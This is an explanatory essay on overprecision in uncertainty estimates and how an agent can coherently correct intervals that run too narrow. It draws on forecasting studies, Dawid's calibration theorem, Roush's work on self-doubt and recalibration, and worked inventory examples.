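# How an agent should act when it knows its own uncertainty estimates run too narrow

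## What does it mean to know that your estimates run too narrow?

A forecaster who is unsure of a quantity can give a range and the probability that it contains the true value. Over many forecasts, people's ranges usually contain the true value less often than they predicted. Ben-David and Graham (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, gathered more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from company executives and found that the actual return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. Psychologists call this fault overprecision, meaning that the stated ranges are too narrow for the errors forecasters make.

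Suppose the forecaster accepts this record. They still have to invest money or order stock, but they now have good reason to distrust the beliefs they would normally use to decide. Decision theorists and epistemologists have proposed several responses. The forecaster might widen the ranges until they fit the record, plan for the worst plausible case, pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, or let somebody else decide. These responses conflict, and some have awkward consequences, such as a series of choices that loses money or a refusal to act at all.

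### Credence, coverage and coherence

An agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain. For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the agent spreads its credence over many values. An interval is a range that holds a stated share of that credence, such as 90% between 12 and 20 degrees.

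Coverage is the share of an agent's stated intervals that contain the true value. If a weather forecaster gives a hundred 90% intervals and 60 of them contain the actual temperature, the coverage is 60%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. This forecaster is poorly calibrated, and so is one who announces a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains only half the time. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving nine intervals that run from minus infinity to plus infinity and a tenth so thin that it almost certainly misses.

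Expected utility connects credences to choices. The agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies each number by the credence in that outcome, and adds up the products. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1 whatever the weather, and getting soaked lowers it by 5. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −1.5, compared with −1 for carrying it, so the agent should carry it. With a credence of 0.1, leaving it at home has an expected utility of −0.5, so the agent should leave it.

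An agent is coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is not coherent. This person regards 60 cents as a fair price both for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and pays back exactly one dollar, which is a sure loss of 20 cents whatever the weather. No set of bets that a coherent agent regards as fair can lead to a sure loss.

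A forecaster can be coherent without being well calibrated. One whose intervals are half as wide as they should be may still obey every law of probability, because those laws only require credences to be consistent with one another. No set of bets would guarantee this forecaster a loss, but anyone who knows the forecaster's record can expect to profit by betting against it. Suppose the truth falls outside the forecaster's 90% intervals 40% of the time. If the forecaster sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar when the truth falls outside the interval, the buyer gains 30 cents per ticket on average.

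### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers largely unrelated mistakes. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three of them. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has ranked herself too high. The third mistake, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and people can make it even when they think they did badly. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5, and 20 of them scored above 5, the group is overprecise.

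Moore and Healy then measured all three in the same people. They gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University eighteen trivia quizzes of ten questions each and asked for a probability for every possible score. On hard quizzes the students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a point on average, yet ranked themselves too low against others. On easy quizzes they underestimated their scores by 0.22 of a point and ranked themselves too high. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The students' ranges held the actual score 73.1% of the time, although their confidence in those ranges averaged 90.5%. The gap was widest before they had seen the quiz, when the ranges held the score only 55.1% of the time. To explain the reversals between hard and easy quizzes, Moore and Healy suppose that people adjust uncertain guesses towards what they expected beforehand. They admit that this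 theory explains little about when overprecision occurs.

### Errors with and without a known direction

If you know that your estimates tend to be too high or too low, you can easily correct them. For example, a builder whose jobs finish on average two weeks later than quoted can add two weeks to the next quote.

You can't tell from overprecision alone whether to raise or lower an estimate. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examines 14,800 forecasts by chief financial officers of the yearly return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The average forecast and the average outcome were both about 5.0%, so moving every forecast up or down would have made them worse on average. But the executives' ranges implied a standard deviation (a measure of how far outcomes scatter around their mean) of 5.5%, while actual returns had one of 17.1%.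 An executive who learns this knows that the next return will probably land further from the forecast than the stated range suggests, but not whether it will be higher or lower.

Most real records contain both kinds of error, and arithmetic can separate them. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation. If the builder's jobs run two weeks late on average, with a standard deviation of three weeks, the average squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. Adding two weeks to each quote removes the 4 but leaves the 9, so if the quotes allow for a standard deviation of only one week, the builder is still overprecise.

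### From a record to a widening factor

A record of coverage can tell an agent how much wider its estimates ought to be. The widening factor is the number by which a stated spread must be multiplied to match the record of errors. Suppose that the errors centre on zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In any normal distribution, 90% of the outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and 60% lie within 0.842. An agent's 90% interval therefore reaches 1.645 *stated* standard deviations to each side. If such intervals hold the truth only 60% of the time, the same distance must equal 0.842 *actual* standard deviations. Hence

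actual spread ÷ stated spread = 1.645 ÷ 0.842 ≈ 1.95.

Suppose an agent's 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. If its errors are normally distributed with mean zero, their standard deviation is nearly twice what the agent's intervals imply. The factor would be 1.28 if the intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, and 2.44 if they contained it 50% of the time.

We can check the method against the finance chiefs' data. Their 80% intervals contained the actual return 31.5% of the time, which gives a factor of about 3.2 by the same calculation. Dividing the two standard deviations, 17.1 by 5.5, gives 3.1, so the normal curve is a reasonable approximation, at least for these forecasts.

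The factor is only as reliable as the record used to estimate it. Twelve hits in twenty intervals is a coverage of 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 38% to 82%, and the factor anywhere from 1.2 to 3.3. A long record can also hold less information than its length suggests. All the executives who answer in the same quarter are forecasting the same number, and in the first quarter of 2008 all 280 respondents missed, which should count as a single surprise.

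No single widening factor fits every forecast an agent makes. Marco Del Negro's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) compares the squared errors of professional forecasters of American growth and inflation with the variances those forecasters had stated. One to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so the stated standard deviations needed widening by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below one, so these forecasters should if anything have narrowed their estimates. The margins of error are large, especially for inflation, but a forecaster who applied the long-range factor to everything would probably make the short-range estimates too wide. The factor can also change with the stated probability. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested a small language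 model whose 90% intervals contained the true value 63% of the time and whose 99% intervals contained it 64% of the time, which would put the factor at 1.8 for the 90% intervals and 2.8 for the 99% intervals.

### A shop that orders before it knows demand

The newsvendor problem, a standard problem in operations research, shows how such a factor could affect a decision. A shop must order stock before it knows how much customers will want. Its demand forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so its 90% interval runs from about 84 to 116. Over many such forecasts, demand was above the mean as often as below it, but the 90% intervals contained actual demand only 60% of the time. The record therefore implies a standard deviation of about 19.5 and a 90% interval from about 68 to 132.

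Each unit sells for 10, and unsold units are worthless. The unit cost can be 1, 5 or 9. Ordering one unit too few forgoes the profit on a sale, which is the price minus the cost. Ordering one too many wastes the cost. The critical fraction compares the two:

critical fraction = (price − cost) ÷ price.

| Unit cost | Lost on each missed sale | Lost on each unsold unit | Critical fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
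| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

A high critical fraction means that running out costs the shop more than having leftovers, and a low one means the opposite. The shop does best to order enough that the probability of meeting all demand equals the critical fraction, so the spread of the forecast can change the best order even though the mean stays at 100.

### Knowing about one's ignorance and failing to use it

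Four experiments in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2024) suggest that an agent who is aware of knowing little does not automatically spread its credence widely. A manuscript by Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) describes three of them in detail. A typical question was how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. The answer is uncertain because commuters differ from one another (aleatory uncertainty) and because the person answering does not know exactly how Philadelphia's commuting times are distributed (epistemic uncertainty). Someone with the census table faces only the aleatory uncertainty. Anyone else should spread credence more widely than their best guess at the distribution, since that guess may be centred in the wrong place.

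Participants used sliders to divide the probability among several ranges of values. The experimenters measured how concentrated each answer was with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. A score of 0 means equal probability in every range, and 1 means all of it in a single range. They compared this score with the concentration of the census data and with the concentration justified by how many people actually fell in the ranges the participant thought most likely. As an example, they describe an imaginary judge who estimates finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon. This judge spreads probability more evenly than the real times are spread, but is still overprecise because he or she put 38% on a range in which fewer than 8% of the runners finished.

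In the first experiment, with 594 people recruited online, the average concentration was 0.435. The census data had a concentration of 0.404, and good calibration would have required 0.238. On average, confidence was about 10 percentage points above accuracy. The experimenters had told some participants the city's median, and these participants placed their probability more accurately. The others knew less and should have spread their probability more widely, but the two groups concentrated it about equally (0.433 with the median and 0.437 without).

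Perhaps they had not thought about what they were missing. The second experiment, with 672 people, made the missing information hard to overlook. One group learned the most common range for each of three questions, then read that they would not get this help for the next three. Losing it had no measurable effect on how widely they spread their answers.

In the third experiment, 960 people who had passed a short mathematics test answered one of two kinds of question. Half estimated, for example, the percentage of a city's workers in the most common range of commuting times. The others picked the range they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random worker fell in it. The second number should be lower than the first unless people are certain they picked the right range. The average answers were 42.4% and 41.0%, which did not differ statistically significantly, while the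 true figures were 41.0% and 28.0%. Participants estimated the share in the most common range accurately, but they were too confident that they had picked that range, so they overestimated the chance for their own pick by 13 points.

Some participants in each half also rated their confidence that they could identify the most common range, and these ratings revealed an effect of ignorance. Among those "not at all confident", estimates of the chance were 14 points lower than estimates of the percentage. Among the "extremely confident", they were 15 points higher, which no amount of knowledge can justify. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should combine them. Averaging can make the total smaller than one of its parts, but a second source of uncertainty can only add to the first.

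These were online volunteers working for small bonuses. Experts with regular feedback might do better, but the results for the finance chiefs are some evidence that they don't do much better. Boutros and colleagues found that after a return fell outside an executive's 80% interval, the next interval was 2.0 percentage points wider, starting from an average width of 12.3 points. An interval based on historical returns would have been about 40 points wide. Executives widened their intervals by 3.0 points after the first miss and not at all after the ninth. Boutros and colleagues point out that a rational learner could behave this way if it was convinced enough at the start that returns vary little.

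Asking people to write out their beliefs in full does not seem to help either. *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2022) reports ten preregistered studies in which participants predicted football scores or other people's preferences. Assigning a probability to every possible outcome usually made them more confident in their first guess. Hu and Simmons also doubt that the width of an interval is a good measure of confidence. In one of their studies, width had almost no correlation with willingness to bet on the prediction, while a plain rating of confidence had a modest one. This matters for any correction based on a record of intervals, because the interval an agent states may not reflect the credence it acts on. If the shop's manager already adds a private margin for doubt before placing the order, multiplying the stated spread by 1.95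 will count the same doubt twice.

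## Can an agent coherently believe this about itself?

In the newsvendor example, the shop could replace its stated 90% interval with a wider one that fitted its record. But suppose the manager really was 90% sure that demand would fall inside the narrower interval, while the record implies a 60% chance. The manager cannot coherently hold both credences in the same event and must give one up, but the laws of probability provide no obvious reason to prefer the 60%.

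### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a weather forecaster who each day states a probability of rain for the next day, then learns whether it rained. The forecaster is a Bayesian who starts with coherent credences about everything that might happen and updates by conditionalising, so after learning a fact, their new credence in rain is their old credence in rain given that fact. Each forecast therefore takes account of everything the forecaster knows, including how earlier forecasts turned out.

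To check the forecasts, a tester picks a set of days and compares the share that were rainy with the average forecast for those days. The set might include every day, every day after a wet one, or every day with a forecast close to 30%. The only restriction is that the tester must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Dawid proved that if the set grows without end, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the gap between the two figures will shrink to zero. The theorem also covers intervals, so someone who states a 90% interval every day must be certain that, in the long run, 90% of them will contain the truth.

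The proof starts from the errors on the test days. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and subtract the forecast. On the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of zero whatever has happened so far. Now divide the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total. This total is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. No single error has a variance above 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds

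1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed limit converges to a finite value with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma, a standard result about infinite series, then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to zero, as the theorem requires.

The proof does not concern the actual weather. Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper, gave the example of a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person's beliefs are coherent, but at least one of the forecasts will probably be wrong within a week.

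### Why a bad record changes nothing

A forecaster who states 90% intervals is 90% sure that the next one will contain the truth, whatever the record so far. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the successes are therefore independent, like tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Suppose that only 60 of the first 100 intervals contain the truth. The forecaster gave a result at least this bad a probability of about three in a quadrillion, yet is still 90% sure of the next interval. Dawid concluded that a forecaster who lowers that figure because of the record is incoherent.

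The difficulty does not arise for someone who answers all the questions before getting any feedback. This person might state medians for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and many other quantities, and then learn that 80% of the true values were higher. J. M. Harrison argued in 1977 that such a person should treat the questions as related, because the same mind produced all the answers. A bad result on some of them is then evidence about the rest, so the person can coherently have one credence before seeing the results and another afterwards. The daily forecaster can't appeal to this difference in timing, because they make each forecast after seeing their past results.

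Dawid thought this counted against the theory of coherence. He accepted a version of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything possible unless it is negligible, like a dart hitting one exact point on a board. Conditionalising can never raise a credence of zero, so an agent that breaks the rule can never learn that it was wrong. Lasting miscalibration is common and hardly negligible, but under the theorem a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. "My confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken," he wrote. He advised treating one's own credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify or replace when it doesn't. He admitted that this was incoherent and that nothing guaranteed it would produce better forecasts.

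Kadane was less worried. To have the credences that Dawid describes, a person would need to anticipate every observation and scientific discovery that might bear on tomorrow's rain and decide in advance how to respond to each, which nobody can do. Also, no finite run of failures contradicts a claim about an infinite sequence. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a description of real forecasters, but they don't help someone who has just counted 40 misses in 100.

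### Could any forecaster be immune to miscalibration?

Dawid left open the possibility that some coherent forecaster could account for its own record so well that no sequence of weather would make it miscalibrated. Oakes ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) by imagining a world where the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. If the chance of rain is 20% whenever the forecaster announces 80%, the share of rainy days among those with an 80% forecast approaches 20% over time. The same construction works against any forecaster.

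Oakes's argument needed only one weather sequence on which the forecaster fails, but Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) showed that failure is in one sense the normal case. Suppose two players take turns writing the weather, each adding as many days as they like. The second player makes it snow whenever the forecast probability of snow is below one half and keeps it dry otherwise, continuing until the forecasts look badly wrong. However the first player replies, the forecaster fails infinitely often. Topologists call a set "meagre", meaning small in a sense that doesn't depend on probabilities, if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence out of it. The weather sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set. Belot concluded that Bayesians must be certain of success at a task where success is rare among the possibilities.

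"Rare" here means topologically small, or meagre, and a meagre set can still have probability 1. For example, a forecaster who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is calibrated only on sequences with exactly half heads in the long run. Those sequences form a meagre set, but a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot's result is a reason to doubt that the certainty is rational, but it doesn't show that an ordinary forecaster will probably fail, since events like the weather don't usually react to the forecast.

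In 1985, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued more modestly that long-run calibration gives nobody a reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, because every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost sure that it will be calibrated in the long run. He also distrusted calibration scores over short runs, because forecasters can improve them by making less informative forecasts.

### Self-respect and its limits

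Epistemologists have studied the same problem in single beliefs. Suppose you saw a murder and are 95% sure that John did it. Then you read that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. It seems you should now be less sure, even though you have learned nothing new about John.

This reaction appears to break a principle that the philosopher David Christensen calls Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = n) = n.

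Your credence in a claim q, given that your credence in q is n, should be n. Anyone who is coherent and knows their own credences perfectly has to follow this rule. If you are already certain that your credence is n, supposing it to be n adds no information, so your credence doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes how the same assumptions rule out even mild self-criticism. Suppose you are more than 99% sure of q, and know it, but think there is more than a 5% chance that you are this confident in q and q is false. Then you must give q more than a 5% chance of being false, which contradicts being more than 99% sure of it.

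Sherrilyn Roush, who also wrote that entry, thinks the principle is plausible only when you have no other relevant information about yourself. Merely noticing that you are 95% sure is no reason to change your mind, but learning how often such beliefs are true may well be. Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), therefore adds this second kind of information to the condition. Let PR stand for objective probability, such as the frequency with which beliefs of this sort turn out true. Her equation is

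P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z.

If you are 95% sure of a claim and learn that only 60% of similar claims are true when you are that sure, your credence should become 0.6. For an interval forecaster, q could be the claim that the true value lies within the stated 90% interval, and z could be the fraction of the forecaster's past 90% intervals that contained the true value. The equation can also correct credence upwards, when the record shows underconfidence.

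Roush defends the equation with the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. Under this principle, if you know that the objective chance of something is z, your credence in it should be z, as when you know that a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. The condition in Roush's equation doesn't strictly imply that the objective probability of q is z, though it may seem to, because having a credence is different from its being objectively probable that you have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* address this with a variant of Lewis's principle, under which your credence in q should be z given that B is true and that the chance of q given B is z. Replacing B with "my credence in q is n" gives the equation.

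### When the agent is unsure how reliable it is

Few people know their own reliability exactly. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, takes the case of a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel for fifty extra miles and is 99% sure of it. Then she sees that she is flying at 10,500 feet. Above 10,000 feet, lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing. Suppose she now thinks it 50% likely that her 99% is trustworthy. If it isn't, she has no idea where the right figure lies between 0 and 1, which averages out at 0.5. Her new credence is a weighted average:

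0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

If she thinks it 70% likely that her judgement is impaired, the answer falls to about 0.65. A pilot who started at 0.7 would drop only to 0.6 under the first assumption, and one who started at 0.5 would not move. Overprecision has a similar effect on yes-or-no questions, because allowing for errors of unknown direction moves a credence towards 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5 the pilot uses for the case in which she is impaired. If she thought that oxygen-starved pilots usually overestimate their fuel, she might use 0.2 instead and end up at about 0.6. Roush's method can take such information into account, but the pilot has to get it from another source.

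### Objections to Roush's equation

The most serious worry is that the witness's credences may be incoherent. If the witness is certain of having a credence of 0.95 and certain that their reliability at that credence is 0.6, the equation gives them a second credence of 0.6 in the same claim. Roush replies that people are never quite certain of such things, and that the slightest uncertainty removes the contradiction.

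It removes less than Roush suggests. Suppose the witness is 99% sure of the condition in the equation and obeys the equation. Then their credence in John's guilt is at least 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594, and the remaining 1% can add at most 0.01. This puts their credence between 0.594 and 0.604, so they can't still be 95% sure that he is guilty. She accepts that someone who combines these beliefs violates the Principal Principle. But that person can't get to 0.6 by conditionalising, because their credence in John's guilt given their own unreliability is still close to 0.95.

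The order of events solves this problem. Before reading the research, the witness might give a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that such identifications are right only 60% of the time. They might be 60% sure of John's guilt if the hypothesis is true and 99% sure if it is false, which makes them about 95% sure overall. Once the research convinces them, they move to 60%. They are never highly confident of John's guilt while convinced that such identifications are unreliable, and they now distrust the judgement they made before reading. The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga had already recommended this attitude towards one's earlier self. Roush objects that blaming only an earlier self gives the present self no reason to revise, but if the present credence comes only from the earlier judgement, that judgement's unreliability seems a sufficient reason to revise.

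Another difficulty is that the Principal Principle applies only when the agent has no further relevant information. General research about eyewitnesses would be a poor guide for someone who had known John for twenty years. Roush requires the estimate of reliability to account for everything relevant to each judgement. That requirement is right, but the more closely a record has to match the present case, the fewer past judgements it will contain.

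A larger dispute concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged one's other evidence. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz describe two people, Anton and Ana, who reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Anton reasons correctly and Ana doesn't. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right 60% of the time. If they match their confidence to that rate, each ends up 60% sure of their own conclusion, and Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should instead be 60% confident in the conclusion the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ana can't follow this rule, because she doesn't know she misread the evidence. An agent that wants to act on its own record needs a rule it can follow, so matching confidence to reliability seems acceptable even though it gives Anton no credit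 for reasoning well.

Some philosophers go further than Sliwa and Horowitz and hold that a pilot who did the sum correctly may keep her original belief that she has enough fuel, even if she should doubt that her evidence supports it. Horowitz replies that such a pilot would have to think she had reached the truth by luck. If she did this repeatedly and counted each belief as a success, she could come to think she had a good track record without ever checking the tank.

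### The estimate as an instrument reading

Dawid noted that his dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were only a statistical system, because nobody regards such a system as infallible. An agent can treat its own first estimate the same way, as a reading, like the number on a thermometer, and not yet as a credence. It then checks how far such readings have been from the truth in the past, and adopts as its credence the probability of each outcome given the reading and that record. Roush similarly recommends treating the fact that you believe something just as you would treat the fact that somebody else believes it.

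An agent can coherently believe that its uncertainty estimates run too narrow, because it treats them as evidence and still has only one credence in each event. It can assign a high probability to the estimates being overprecise, and if they have a bad record, it can change how it uses the next one. Dawid's theorem applies to the corrected forecasts, so the agent must be certain that those will be calibrated in the long run.

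Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, built a model of this kind to correct experts' estimates. One expert had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years, giving a median and a 90% range each time. The true number fell outside the range in 18 of the years, when two or three misses would have been normal. The model estimated three multipliers from the 26 results, one for the medians and one for each side of the range. The expert's medians appeared to be about two and a half times too high. For another quantity, the model widened the expert's range from 572–865 to 2–1,490 and lowered the median from 712 to 335.

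The correction is so large that one might ask whether the expert's opinion was worth having. Clemen and Lichtendahl also fitted a version that used data from all seven experts in the original study to inform the estimate for each, and it gave a similar range of 0 to 1,418. Later models are more flexible. For example, the model in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) lets an expert's bias vary with the true value.

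The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that if experts suspect you of adjusting their judgements, you may both be on "the escalator to perdition". They will start to allow for your correction, so their old record will no longer reflect how they make judgements. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong reply. An agent that corrects itself faces the same danger, because it knows about the correction. It has to keep making its first estimates as it did when it made the record, without widening them in anticipation of the correction.

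### A forecast corrected by ten past errors

A simpler model shows what a short record can do. Suppose that the shop has made ten earlier demand forecasts. Divide each error by the standard deviation that the shop had stated, and call the result u. The shop assumes that these scaled errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation k, where k is the unknown widening factor. For a given k, the probability density of a single scaled error is proportional to

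(1/k) × exp(−u²/2k²).

Write S for the sum of the ten squared values. Multiplying the ten densities together gives k⁻¹⁰ × exp(−S/2k²). The shop also needs a prior, meaning its credences about k before seeing any errors. A common choice when little is known is 1/k, which makes a factor between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4. To forecast the next error, multiply the prior, the record and the density of the new error, and then add up over all possible values of k. The result is proportional to

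(S + u²)^(−11/2).

This is a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled by the square root of S/10. It is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal curve, because each possible k contributes a normal curve of a different width and the widest ones supply most of the probability far from the centre.

Suppose the square root of S/10 is 1.95, the factor used for the shop earlier. The stated forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

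| Range | As stated | Widened by exactly 1.95 | With the factor uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 to 116 | 68 to 132 | 65 to 135 |
| 95% | 80 to 120 | 62 to 138 | 57 to 143 |
| 99% | 74 to 126 | 50 to 150 | 38 to 162 |
| 99.9% | 67 to 133 | 36 to 164 | 11 to 189 |

The corrected 95% range is 2.2 times as wide as the stated one. Most of the change comes from the factor k itself, and uncertainty about k adds about 14% to the width. With ten errors to estimate it from, k could easily be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4. This uncertainty adds 39% to the width of the 99.9% range, so a shop that ignored it would badly underestimate the chance of extreme demand.

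The answer also depends on how much the agent trusted itself at the start. *The calibration question* proposes that people may put some of a bad record down to luck, as long as they balance this against how little they know. The model can represent this balance. If the shop starts with as much trust in its stated ranges as if it had already seen ten other errors of exactly the expected size, the corrected 95% range is only 68 to 132. Overcoming stronger initial trust would take a longer record.

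### Does the doubt ever end?

The corrected range could also be too narrow. The shop has assumed that its errors are normally distributed, that they are independent once k is fixed, and that the next one will resemble the last ten. If a shared cause, such as a recession, makes the ten errors only as informative as four independent ones, the 95% range should be 46 to 154. The shop could be wrong about that range too, and the same doubt seems to apply to every further correction.

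David Hume based a sceptical argument on this in the eighteenth century. If we doubt a belief because our reasoning is fallible, we should also doubt our estimate of that fallibility, then doubt the new estimate, and so on. He thought logic requires each new doubt to weaken the belief further, until nothing is left of it. A forecaster who applied this argument to intervals would end up with ranges too wide to help with any decision.

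Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, found gaps in this argument. Doubting an earlier doubt might restore some of the original confidence, because the first correction could have been too large. Even if every step reduces confidence, the total reduction can stay limited. If the first extra doubt widens a range by 14%, the next by 7%, the next by 3.5%, and so on, the range never becomes more than about 31% wider. If every doubt widened it by 14%, it would grow without limit. The agent can't work out by logic alone which of these sequences it faces. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, makes the more basic objection that reason does not oblige anyone to keep repeating the doubt.

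Roush proposes that an agent should correct its estimate again only if it has new evidence about how reliable the corrected estimate is. The original record doesn't count as new evidence. The agent would need a record of past cases in which it made the same kind of first estimate and then applied the same correction, and the number of such cases falls quickly with each further correction. If the shop has tested its corrected 95% range on ten further forecasts and the outcome fell inside the range every time, the true coverage could still be as low as 69%. Ten forecasts are too few to justify another adjustment in either direction.

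The last correction may still be wrong when the evidence runs out. The shop can prepare for some failures by giving a little credence in advance to other models, such as one in which recessions make its errors larger, so that a run of misses will shift its beliefs coherently. But it can't list every way it could be wrong. If the misses continue and none of its models can account for them, it will have to replace the whole set, as Dawid recommended, even though doing so is incoherent.

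## Does widening the intervals afterwards repair them?

Clemen and Lichtendahl needed a statistical model of each expert's errors to make their correction. A forecaster with a long record could use a simpler method, which is to take all the events they had called 80% likely and count how many happened. If only 70% did, they could say 70% from then on whenever they would have said 80%. Doing this for every probability from 0 to 1 produces a calibration curve, f, which turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p). Recalibration means replacing stated probabilities or intervals with corrected ones, using a record of past errors.

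### One curve for every probability

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that such a curve can't change anything if the old and new probabilities are both coherent. The shop's demand forecast, a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, shows why. The shop can cut it into five slices that it considers equally likely: below 91.6, 91.6 to 97.5, 97.5 to 102.5, 102.5 to 108.4, and above 108.4. Demand must fall in exactly one of them, and each has a stated probability of 1/5. The correction depends only on the stated number, so all five slices get the same new probability, f(1/5). The new probabilities must add up to 1, so

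5 × f(1/5) = 1, and therefore f(1/5) = 1/5.

Now take the event that demand falls in one of the three lowest slices. Its stated probability is 3/5, so its corrected probability is f(3/5). But the corrected probabilities of the three slices must add up to the same figure:

f(3/5) = f(1/5) + f(1/5) + f(1/5) = 3/5.

The shop can cut a continuous distribution into any number n of equally likely slices, not only five, and the same two steps give f(k/n) = k/n for every fraction between 0 and 1. An event can't be less probable than a smaller event inside it, so the curve f never decreases. Since f also leaves every fraction unchanged, it must leave the irrational numbers between them unchanged too.

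The conflict appears in the shop's interquartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, or from about 93 to 107. The shop thinks demand is as likely to fall inside this range as outside it, so it gives each event a probability of 1/2. If the standard deviation should really be 19.5, the correct probabilities are 27% inside and 73% outside. To correct both, f(1/2) would have to equal 27% and 73% at once, but it can have only one value.

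A shop that used a curve anyway would expose itself to a sure loss. Suppose the curve turns every 80% into 70% and every 20% into 30%. This works for a single yes-or-no question, since 70% and 30% add up to 100%. But the five slices would each go from 20% to 30%, for a total of 150%.

Dividing the five numbers by their total makes them coherent again, but it also turns each of them back into 20%. When the events aren't equally likely, this division makes the result depend on how finely the forecaster describes the possibilities. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, discuss a popular curve for yes-or-no events:

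f(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With γ = 0.61, the curve turns 80% into 70%, 20% into 30% and 10% into 21%. If a forecaster gives rain 80% and a dry day 20%, the corrected probability of rain is 70%. If the forecaster instead splits the dry day into 10% cloudy and 10% sunny, the corrected probabilities add up to 111%, and dividing by that total lowers the probability of rain to 63%.

The theorem doesn't apply if the original numbers were incoherent. Kadane and Fischhoff take this possibility seriously because people answering on a scale from 0 to 100% may not be reporting probabilities at all. A curve could then turn poor answers into usable probabilities, but the right curve would depend on how the questioner had asked. In a common test, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how sure they are. They tend to be overconfident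 on sets of questions where they get 60% right and underconfident on sets where they get 80% right, plausibly because they start out expecting to get about 70% right and adjust too little. A curve fitted to the hard questions would lower their confidence on the easy ones, where it should rise.

Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that recalibration makes sense only when conditions match those of the original record. They prefer giving people prompt feedback, so that their answers need no correction. That may work in some settings, but the finance chiefs saw the stock market's return every time and still widened their ranges only slightly after a miss.

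### Stretching a quantity

The shop can avoid the theorem by correcting the possible values of demand and leaving the probabilities alone. It keeps the mean at 100 and moves every other value 1.95 times as far from it, and each moved value keeps its old probability. This gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 19.5. The shop then derives all its other beliefs about demand from this distribution, so they are coherent. The probability that demand falls in the old interquartile range drops from 50% to 27%, and the probability that it falls outside rises from 50% to 73%.

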